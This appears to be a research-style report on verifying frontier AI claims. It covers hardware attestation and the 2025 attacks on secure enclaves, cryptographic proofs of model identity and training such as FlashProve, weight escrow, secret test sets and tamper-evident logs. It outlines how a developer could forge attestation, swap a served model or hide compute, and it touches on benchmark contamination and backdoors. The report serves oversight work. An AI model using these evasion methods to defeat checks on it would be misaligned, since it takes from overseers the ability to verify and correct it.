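TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI certificates. Chuang and colleagues took keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys, they could sign any report without using a protected environment. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for GPUs while running the work unprotected, by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

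According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), an outside thief would need to get into the building and take over the server's operating system. A developer that owns the server already controls both. Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

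A dishonest developer would need to compromise only one machine to fake a safety test result. Faking a compute total would take more work if the attester had a register of the developer's chips. The maker's certificate ties each key to one processor, so the developer would have to compromise every server whose receipts it wanted to change. That would mean about 1,600 servers if the 12,500 undeclared chips were on the register, with eight in each server. The equipment is cheap and reusable, but the work would probably involve many employees, any of whom might report it.

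Remote attestation still catches honest mistakes, such as testing the wrong checkpoint. If the developer owns the machine and is willing to lie, attestation does little to lower f, the probability that an attester certifies a false claim.

### What the makers said

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, and that it had said so in 2021, so it did not plan to add the attacks to the public list of security flaws. It recommended a setting on its two newest generations of server processor as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both generations among those the later attack applies to, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*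 (2025) and plans no mitigation.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors through an update. A proper fix would need new hardware, and in September 2026 Sakurai considered waiting for one unrealistic.

The makers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, who rent machines in a guarded data centre and mainly want protection from other software on those machines. It is much less helpful when the attester is mainly concerned about the company that runs the data centre. Intel also advised relying parties to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected, which requires knowing who has custody of the hardware.

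### Guarded sites, sealed housings and several makers

Much of the work since the attacks has been on identifying that custodian. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a statement in which an owner, such as a cloud company, confirms that a particular Intel machine belongs to it. Intel now includes this in its attestation software, according to Sakurai. AMD offers cloud companies something similar.

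Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, lets any organisation sign a certificate for the unique number of each of its Intel, AMD or Arm processors. The attester checks that the number in the signed report matches the one in the owner's certificate. A report from a machine outside the organisation would fail this check even if an attacker had stolen that machine's key. The check adds about five milliseconds.

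TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation guards its machines properly and does not attack them itself. It is therefore useful when a developer rents from an independent cloud company. If the developer owns the machine, as Google does, the certificate only confirms that the company under examination has physical access to it. A cloud company that has invested in the developer is only partly independent. Even a fully independent one may not satisfy a rival government. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that governments can secretly compel companies in their jurisdiction to hand over data.

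In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations keep a joint register of chips and their locations. Members confirm in person where a machine is, and a majority has to approve each new entry, so the register doesn't rely on the owner's word alone. This is closer to the surprise examinations that American investment advisers face, because somebody other than the custodian looks at the asset. Verifying every processor individually is slow, but it might be acceptable for a few machines used only for safety tests. The attester could keep those machines in a jointly guarded room like the one Cankaya proposed for recomputing training runs.

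FlexHEG would put the chip and its memory in a protective enclosure, so nobody could attach equipment between the two without opening it. Opening it would erase the signing key and could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks by governments, a much higher standard than anything on sale in 2025 had met.

A third approach is to run the same test on chips from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result more trustworthy but the weights and test questions less secure. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each maker's protection, independently of the others. With three makers, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking all three and faking a unanimous result, but the chance that at least one leaks the weights or questions rises to 27%.

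Adding a second chipmaker probably helps less than it seems to, because chips from different makers can share weaknesses. The Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks each worked against both Intel and AMD processors, which encrypt memory in a similar way, so a second maker would have done little to stop either attack.

### Trusting the chip maker

Remote attestation reduces the need to trust a developer but requires trust in the company that made its chips. According to Sakurai, the chipmaker knows either the signing key or the secret behind it. A dishonest chipmaker, or a government that can compel a chipmaker, could therefore produce valid reports for machines that never ran the software. With Nitro Enclaves, a single company, Amazon, provides the protection, signs the attestation and owns the machine.

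The maker also has a commercial interest, since AI developers are among its customers. It would risk its reputation by forging reports for one of them, so outright fraud seems unlikely. It has a weaker incentive to publicise flaws, or to withdraw its certificates from thousands of chips that a large customer is using. TEE Anchor lets the machine's owner withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the maker, but this doesn't help if the developer owns the machine.

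Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG designs to be open source, with a supply chain that every party can monitor, so that a government would not have to trust a foreign manufacturer. Existing methods are far from this standard. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. The technology behind 15 of them was already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

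## Cryptographic proofs of training and of model identity

Chip attestation depends on secret keys that someone with access to the machine may be able to extract. Cryptographic proofs don't rely on such keys. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its hidden weights, then proves mathematically that a particular result came from them, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Researchers can now produce such proofs for short replies from a model with 400 billion parameters, but nobody has yet produced one for a frontier training run.

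### A proof on four hidden weights

Suppose a model consists of a single matrix multiplication with four secret weights, 3 and 5 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. A user sends the inputs 2 and 4. The first output is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26, and the second is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The developer can prove both outputs without revealing the weights:

1. Before the user asks anything, the developer publishes a commitment to each weight. Commitments built from elliptic curves have a useful property that hashes lack: anyone can add them together or multiply them by known numbers without learning what they contain. Each one also includes a secret random number, so nobody can find a weight by trying likely values.
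2. The developer sends the outputs, 26 and 10.
3. The checker picks two random multipliers, such as 7 and 9, and combines the outputs: 7 × 26 + 9 × 10 = 272.
4. The checker combines the four commitments in matching proportions, which are 14, 28, 18 and 36. The result should be a commitment to 272, because 14 × 3 + 28 × 5 + 18 × 1 + 36 × 2 = 272. The developer confirms this by revealing the same combination of its secret random numbers.

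If the developer had sent 11 instead of 10, the outputs would have combined to 281 and the check would have failed. Two errors could cancel, for example if the developer added 9 to the first output and subtracted 7 from the second. But the developer would have to know the multipliers in advance, and real systems choose them from a range too large for guessing to work.

A single random check can cover thousands of outputs in this way. For very long sums, many systems use the sumcheck protocol. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as reducing a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of random questions, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For functions such as exponentials, the developer shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table. The developer can also derive the random questions from a hash of its own earlier messages,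 which lets it produce the whole proof without a checker present.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the properties such a proof needs. Completeness means an honest developer can always produce an acceptable proof of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest developer has a negligible chance of producing one for a false statement. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

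In the earlier formula, completeness makes t equal to 1 and soundness makes f almost zero. One recent system has a soundness error of 2^−103, or about one in 10^31. These values apply only to the exact statement proved, which is usually much narrower than the claim a relying party cares about.

Zero knowledge also doesn't stop the answers from revealing something about the weights. In the example, the output 26 gives the user one equation for the two weights in the first row, and a second question could provide another. A real model has many layers, and the proof hides the results that pass between them.

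The checker needs only the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights. The checker tests the numbers, so it doesn't matter which machine produced the answer. Xia and colleagues point out that the guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip vendor. A rival government could therefore write its own checking software and run it in its own country, without the guarded room that recomputing a training run would require.

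### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick with weights compressed to 4 bits.

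| Step | What happens | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit | The developer publishes a commitment to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests; a 6.5 MB download for the checker |
| Answer | The model replies | As for any other reply |
| Prove | The developer's prover redoes the computation and proves it | About 110 tokens per second on one H100; a proof of about 19 MB for a 1,024-token request |
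| Check | Anyone with the commitment, question and reply runs the checker | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

FlashProve builds its commitments from hashes and an error-correcting code. The code spreads any change in the weights across much of the encoded data, so a few random samples are enough to detect it.

Producing a proof took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The vLLM figure is for processing a prompt, which takes less time per token than generating a reply, so the overhead would be smaller relative to generation.

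Anthropic's team also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The Lean proofs cover a slow checker written in Lean but not the fast one written in C++, although the two checkers agreed on every test proof. An attester relying on the fast checker could also run the slow one on the few proofs that matter most.

### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

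Each proof covers at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a long conversation or an agent's work on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests allowed a single attempt to use 100 million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove that many tokens across separate short sequences in about ten and a half days, but it could not prove a single attempt of that length.

By default, FlashProve also checks only one token per request, the one to which the model gives the highest probability of following the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but it permits tokens other than the most likely one. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that passing this check does not establish how the text was generated.

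A more serious problem is that FlashProve proves the output of an integer version of the model. Most services use floating-point arithmetic, whose small rounding differences can change which token comes next. Anthropic's team compared 192 stored floating-point replies with the integer model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position. On two sets of ordinary text, the integer model's preferred token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match at every position, even at the lower rate.

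A provider could solve this by serving the integer version to customers. Otherwise, a safety test with valid proofs would apply to a different version of the model from the one customers use. Compressed weights cause the same problem in a protected environment.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes several other limits. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use a subset of their parameters for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

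### Slower proofs and cheaper checks

Proofs of this kind have become much faster. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae. FlashProve is about 5,700 times faster at its best rate, though the two may have used different hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed proving a model's test results and later checking that the served model has the same weights, but demonstrated this only on small models.

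*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves more about each reply, covering every generated token, the random choices between tokens and the decision to stop. A FlashProve proof cannot show that a provider cut a reply short. Sable proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents, and handled up to 16,384 tokens. Its proofs are larger, at 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

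Other researchers accept weaker guarantees so that providers can keep serving models as they do now. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes recording the intermediate results of ordinary floating-point serving and proving a random sample of them, with an allowance for rounding. The prover derives the sample from a hash of its own records, so a dishonest prover could discard an unfavorable sample and try again. The default setting takes 315 samples to allow for 2^64 such attempts.

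That default reliably catches a provider only if at least half the computation or tokens in a category are wrong. A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and costs about 6.6 times as much. The default could still catch a provider that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, which is probably the more tempting fraud.

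Statistical checks require even less computation. In *TOPLOC*, the provider records short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as the model generates text. Another party with the model repeats the calculations and checks whether the fingerprints are close enough. In tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the number format, without false alarms. Checking takes a fraction of the original computation, but Song notes that the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. Such a check could therefore work for an attester with custody of the weights, but not for a customer of a closed model.

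*Maverick* (2026), unrelated to Meta's model of that name, lets a user's computer check the matrix multiplications that a remote server performs for an open-weight model. The server does almost no extra work. A laptop and a desktop reached 7 to 33 tokens per second on a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4 that neither could run alone.

### Connecting a test to the model on sale

An attester could use proofs of identity to link a safety test to the model that customers later receive:

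1. The developer commits to the weights, and the attester records the commitment.
2. The attester runs its tests and requires a proof with each answer.
3. The attester names the commitment in the certificate.
4. After release, the attester sends ordinary-looking requests through a customer account, picks some of the replies at random, and only then asks for proofs against the same commitment.

The provider should learn which requests the attester will check only after it has replied to them. Otherwise, it could send only those requests to the certified model. It can't produce a valid proof for a reply it has already sent from another model, so the attester should treat a missing proof as a failed check.

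As with randomly checked training segments, checking 300 replies gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that answers 1% of requests with another model. Proving 300 requests of 1,024 tokens would take one H100 about 47 minutes. Even with an overhead of 94 times per proof, a provider that proved one in every thousand replies to all its customers would add less than 10% to its GPU time. The computation needed for each proof is therefore a smaller obstacle to this use than the short context and the integer arithmetic.

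Proofs like these would have revealed that the Llama 4 Maverick that LMArena voters saw differed from the one Meta released, but they would not have verified everything METR took on trust about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also tested a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which would have had a different commitment if its weights were different. A proof could identify each version but could not show that they differed only in their safeguards.

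Ticong adds that customers must get the commitment from a party they trust. Otherwise, a provider could commit to a cheaper model, label it with the expensive model's name and supply valid proofs. The attester's certificate can prevent this because it states which commitment belongs to the tested model. However, FlashProve limits each commitment to about 16 million requests, after which a new one is needed. Each new commitment presumably has a different fingerprint, so someone would have to show that it covers the same weights as the old one.

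### Why a training run is harder to prove

Proving any AI computation takes a lot of computing power and memory. AI chips are fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, but proofs use much larger whole numbers. The prover also has to commit to every intermediate result, and these results can take up far more space than the model. Training adds a backward pass and a weight update at every step, and a frontier run has millions of steps. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fitted on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

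In 2025, Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that ratio, the 20,000 chips in the worked example would need about 123,000 years to prove their 90-day run.

FlashProve's speed suggests that this estimate may now be far too high. The model in the worked example uses about 25 times as many parameters per token as Llama 4 Maverick. If proving time grew in proportion, 20,000 H100s would take about nine years to prove the forward passes for all 2.5×10^13 training tokens. The backward passes involve about twice as much arithmetic, which would bring the total to roughly 27 years, so proving the whole run would still be impractical. Nobody has built a prover that does this, and training might require computation that the calculation leaves out.

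Rounding is also a bigger problem in training. A provider can serve an integer version of a finished model, but training in integer arithmetic would produce different weights, so a proof of that training would not cover the run that produced the developer's model.

### What proofs of training have shown so far

Researchers have mostly avoided these difficulties by proving something smaller than a full training run.

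| System | What it proves | Scale | Time to produce the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on text the auditor chose | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| VFT | One step of fine-tuning, with a method for combining steps into one certificate | 2,048 tokens; model size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |

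zkLLMPoT proves a model's test score, not how the model was trained, although its name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training". The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text. The developer then commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test text, and the developer proves the score. Liang and colleagues use this order so that the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test text. The same order would have removed much of the doubt about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, provided that the questions had stayed secret until after the commitment.

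The times for zkLLMPoT cover only the main operations that Liang and colleagues benchmarked, so a complete proof would take longer. The proof also applies to an integer copy of the weights. It contains no information about how many steps or FLOP the training took, so it could support a certificate's safety claims but not its compute claims.

VeriLoRA and VFT prove training steps for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. A thousand steps that took two to four minutes to run would therefore take about 34 to 69 hours to prove. That might be acceptable for a small but sensitive change to a model, such as fine-tuning on medical records, but not for a frontier developer's main training run.

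### A blueprint for frontier runs

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a developer could make a frontier training run verifiable while slowing it by less than about 10%. Their design saves most of the cost by proving random samples instead of the whole run:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, the initial weights and the dataset.
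2. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. Devices that the auditor installed on the network hash the messages between machines.
3. After the developer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor picks random steps to check.
4. The developer reruns those steps and supplies the intermediate numbers privately to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove how other programs ran.
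5. The virtual machine confirms that the numbers match the earlier hashes. It then checks a random sample of the individual operations, including the rounding that the GPUs performed.

The network devices are important because the developer produces all the other evidence. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. The approach resembles recomputing sampled segments of a run, but the developer does the recomputation and the auditor never sees the weights.

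Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only parts of this design:

| Part of the design | Measured | Projected for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% overhead, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 1.6–3.3% with the current method | 0.5–1.5% with an optimised one |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Nothing | 81 terabytes, less than 0.1% of the cost |
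| Total | Nothing | About 2–10%, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run |
| Deployable proof of concept | Nothing | Within about 36 months |

The two measured overheads add up to between 3.2% and 11.5%, so the single-digit figure depends partly on the better hashing method. The total excludes the overhead of producing the proofs, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate of 500,000 times, which was for proving the whole computation.

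Scaling from eight chips to many thousands is a larger uncertainty. Developers often split individual layers of a large model across several chips, which must then add up their results. Existing methods for making those sums exactly repeatable reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this loss, and acknowledge that the overhead would be higher without it.

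The paper lists 13 open problems. The central engineering problem is matching the data that crosses the network to the numbers in the model, because communication software splits and reorders the data. The auditor's devices also can't monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine. The design does not yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models.

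The last two gaps are serious because frontier developers now use both techniques widely. They also mean that FlashProve and the blueprint currently apply to different models, since FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models. Counting 36 months from June 2026, the deadline for a proof of concept would be mid-2029. That seems optimistic for a design with so many unsolved parts, although VerInf and FlashProve show how quickly such estimates can change. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers at the University of Birmingham have also discussed proving how much computation a training run used.

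### Undeclared runs, weak tests and false starting data

A proof of one training run gives no information about any other, so the developer in the worked example could still train a second model on its undeclared chips. If regulators combined the two kinds of proof, requiring every public model to match the final weights of a proven run, the developer could not sell the second model, or a secretly fine-tuned version of the first, without failing the check. It could still use either model internally, and only an account of all its chips would help rule that out.

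Proofs also can't improve a poor test. A developer could produce a valid proof that a model passed, even if it passed only because the prompts were weak or the token limit was low. If the grading program contained an error, the proof would confirm only that the faulty program ran as written.

False data at the start is harder to notice. A commitment prevents the developer from changing a file later, but it doesn't prove that the file is what the developer claims. Suppose the "initial" weights had already received 5×10^25 FLOP of training. A later run of 6×10^25 FLOP could have a valid proof and appear to stay below the American threshold, although the total would be 1.1×10^26. An auditor could prevent this trick by requiring the developer to generate the initial weights from a random number chosen by both parties.

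No equally simple rule exists for training data. A proof that starts from a finished synthetic dataset would miss the computation used to generate it, which made up more than three-quarters of the total in the European Commission's example. To count that computation, an attester would have to find out where the text came from, using the developer's records or a separate proof of how a model generated it.

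## Custody of model weights, test questions and records

A commitment fixes a file's contents, but someone still has to keep the file. If the developer deletes the tested weights, an attester who holds only their hash cannot repeat the test. The developer and the attester can decide before training who will keep each asset. A terabyte of secret weights may need a different arrangement from 300 test questions.

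### Model weights

The cheapest arrangement is a public log of file fingerprints, called hashes. The developer hashes every file in the model, signs the list of hashes and enters it in the log. Hashing the 0.8-terabyte model in the worked example takes about 13 minutes at one gigabyte per second. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has published a format in which one signature covers the weights, settings, datasets and the files that split text into tokens. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a signing project that stores signatures in a log, so that a rogue employee cannot secretly release a model under the company's name. NVIDIA already signs every model in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*.

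The hash exposes a swap only if someone independent hashes the released model, which no outsider can do when the model is closed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form with a field for evidence of a model's authenticity. It suggests a secure hash for a model that the developer distributes, but only a web address for one offered as a service, and that address can stay the same when the weights change. Regulators also receive the form only on request, so it does not create a public register.

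Any change to the weights breaks the match, as *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out, so the register needs an entry for every version the developer serves, including compressed ones. A looser fingerprint, based on a model's answers to ordinary questions, could alert an attester that the model served at a web address has changed. *DistDNA* (2026) describes this use but warns against treating similar answers as proof of misconduct. Tan and colleagues note that even a perfect match cannot rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour triggered by a rare input.

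A sealed copy of the weights on the developer's premises would let an attester test the original model again, for example after an accident six months later. The developer and attester would together hash and encrypt the weights, write them to a drive, and lock it in a safe with the attester's numbered seal on the door. If the developer then destroyed or replaced the copy, the attester would find out at the next visit. A one-terabyte drive costs little, so most of the expense would come from visits and guarding.

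Escrow moves the copy to another organisation. Businesses already use it for software they depend on. The software supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer after an agreed event such as the supplier's insolvency, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Under the standard agreements that Pinsent Masons describes, the supplier has 30 days to make the deposit, and the agent then runs the tests the parties have chosen. These can range from confirming that the files are readable to rebuilding the whole application, according to the escrow company Escode. Another agent, Codekeeper, puts the annual cost of escrow at between $50 and $50,000.

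Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) also advertises protection for AI model weights. But software escrow exists to keep a customer in business, so its terms would need to change for attestation. An attester needs the right to test the model after a dispute or serious incident, and nobody needs to give the weights to a customer. Thirty days is too long for a model that may change every week. Testing the deposit matters most, because an escrow agent cannot tell whether an encrypted file contains the certified model or random numbers. Someone the attester trusts therefore has to hash the weights before encryption.

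Under split control, neither side can open the copy alone. Suppose the key to the encrypted weights is 7314. The developer and the attester give a random number, 2950, to one keyholder and the difference, 4364, to the other. Adding the two numbers gives the key. If the arithmetic wraps around after 9999, every possible key is still equally likely to someone who has only one of the numbers. Real keys are far longer. Engineers can also split a key among three holders so that any two can recover it, and the copy stays usable if one share is lost.

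Whoever combines the shares sees the whole key, so both sides must trust the machine that combines them. In a 2024 trial, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic could each approve or refuse every computation on a model and a biology dataset inside a protected environment. The evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, so the trial tested the procedure without risking any secrets.

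### Test questions

An evaluator can easily keep test questions secret before using them by writing them itself, storing them on its own machines and giving the developer only a hash of the set. The hash also protects the developer, because the evaluator cannot replace the questions after seeing the answers without being detected. But testing a closed model means sending the questions to the developer's server, so they stay secret after the first use only if the developer keeps a promise not to store or train on them.

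Exposure to test questions can greatly affect a model's scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available base models, which have had only their main training. After answering one question, some of the models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when the researchers marked every reproduced example as wrong. This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. Most of the tests were public, so the results don't show how often developers leak private questions.

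Evaluators can reduce the risk in several ways. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents, rules out running its private questions on any service that cannot adequately guarantee to delete them or restrict their use. *DEP* (2026), a system for running benchmarks, keeps the official answers and scoring program on the evaluator's server. A developer could still collect the questions and pay experts to answer them, as OpenAI could have done with the 50 held-back FrontierMath problems.

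An evaluator can also retire each question after one use. With 3,000 questions and 300 per test, it can run ten tests before it needs more. The developer can keep every question it sees without gaining an unfair advantage on the next test, if the new questions are not close copies of the old ones. However, scores become harder to compare. If a model can answer half of all such questions, its score on a random 300 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a margin of about 8 points, so a small decline in safety could easily go unnoticed.

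Writing new questions is also expensive when experts have to do it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a cheaper method that generates questions automatically from the scientific papers published in each new six-month period. The resulting puzzles, such as putting fragments of text in order, are a poor substitute for testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

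### A test that neither side can read

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its closed models inside a protected environment. Previously, either the evaluators had to give the developer their questions or the developer had to give them its weights, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark private.

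As in Schnabl and colleagues' system, both sides check the environment's attestation before they upload anything. Either side may redact secret parts of its code, but those parts may use only approved functions that cannot send data out. The test runs only after both sides have approved the code, and they agree beforehand who receives the result. Whoever started the environment can switch it off but has no other privileges.

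AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserve questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In AVERI's test, its staff had access to the transcripts and graded the answers themselves.

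Trask and colleagues cite a computing overhead of less than 5% and say the legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. They also disclose several gaps. The model used some proprietary Google code that nobody had time to replace, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of the code. Outsiders cannot reproduce the exact build of the operating system. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation, and the test ran in Google's cloud, so Google would have been well placed to defeat the protection if it had wanted to. The pilot is much more convincing as a safeguard against test questions accidentally entering training data, which is probably the more common problem. The pilot used a single H100, and the largest models need many.

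### Logs and transcripts

Training logs and test transcripts are most useful if nobody can alter them undetected. In an append-only log, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If the developer edits Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in Wednesday's. The developer could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, so it has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does this hourly, it has at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed.

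The log itself can stay inside the company, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests for records of decisions about AI. The outsider might be a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the date and time. In the EU, courts presume that a timestamp from a "qualified" provider is accurate and that the data it covers has not changed. *Mandato* (2026) proposes such timestamps for the records of AI agents.

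Websites already depend on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to identify them. Its logs arrange hashes in a tree, so anyone can check one entry without downloading the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The same structure can show that a newer log contains everything in an older one. If attesters compare hashes, this makes it hard for a developer to show them different histories.

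An auditor working under the Illinois law could use hashes now. The developer may forbid the auditor to take copies, but a 64-character hash reveals nothing useful about a long document. If the auditor leaves with a list of hashes, the developer cannot later produce an altered file and claim that the auditor approved it.

An append-only log does not prevent a developer from leaving out a training job or entering a false number of chips in the first place. It therefore works best when entries come from machines, or from people who have no reason to expect an audit of that job.

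Records also have to last long enough for someone to question them. Developers that sign the European Commission's code agree to keep their model documentation, including older versions, for ten years after the model goes on the market. They also agree to protect it from "unintended alterations", but that wording doesn't cover deliberate changes. Documentation of a test can consist of a description and results, so an attester should separately require the full transcripts. These take up little space, since an attempt of 100 million tokens is roughly 400 megabytes of text. Training checkpoints are much larger, so the developer could reasonably delete most of them after the attester has recomputed its sample, as long as the hashes stay in the log.

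### Seals and cameras

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor uranium and plutonium that stay in the operator's building. They measure the material, put seals on the containers and install cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not prevent it. Inspectors photograph the unique scratches inside a traditional metal seal before using it, then check the seal against the photograph afterwards to rule out a replacement. If the seals and the camera record are unbroken, the inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". After Iran removed some of the IAEA's cameras in 2022, the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore it.

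This is a useful precedent for custody on a developer's premises, because the IAEA has effective control of the material without taking it away. Its methods apply best to hardware. The attacks on protected environments in 2025 involved attaching equipment to a server's memory, which a sealed case and a camera could reveal. Seals could also protect the safe that holds a copy of the weights, or the devices that record network traffic.

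Nuclear safeguards work less well for model weights, because the next measurement would reveal a missing kilogram of plutonium but not a copied file. Training is more like Iran's centrifuge production, since nobody can go back and observe the weeks that went unmonitored.

### The custodian as a target

The main objection to weight escrow is that it makes the custodian a target for theft. Someone who steals a frontier model gets the result of a very expensive training run and can remove the model's safeguards. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping weights in very few places and warn that protecting them against the most capable governments could take many years. An audit firm or nonprofit would probably start with weaker security than the developer.

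Even transcripts take considerable effort to protect. At METR, only the staff evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also restricts which programs can run on its computers and has outside experts test its security. These precautions are sensible for a small organisation, but model weights would attract much stronger attackers.

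Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer. Giving an unencrypted copy to an equally secure custodian raises the chance of a theft from at least one of them to almost 2%. If the custodian's copy is encrypted, and any two of three keyholders can decrypt it, thieves also have to steal two key shares. If they have an independent 1% chance of stealing each share, their chance of getting two is about 0.03%, so the extra copy would add very little risk even if they already had the encrypted file. The added risk would be higher if the keyholders shared a weakness, such as the same cloud account.

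Keeping a copy of the weights on site adds no new building for thieves to attack, but the developer could destroy the copy, for example by setting fire to the building. A model cannot be rebuilt from its fingerprint, so a fingerprint is useless to thieves but also cannot replace a missing model. The best compromise for a frontier model is probably a public fingerprint and an encrypted copy in a sealed safe on site, with the key split among several holders. Ordinary escrow makes more sense for older models, or for a developer that may soon go out of business.

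Government facilities have better guards than most companies could afford, but the objection is also that a custodian could use the model for itself, or threaten to. The US government already has considerable influence over model releases. Third Way, a think tank, describes a June 2026 export control directive that targeted Anthropic's Fable 5. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A government that also held the weights would have more influence, and other countries would have good reason to distrust its certificates.

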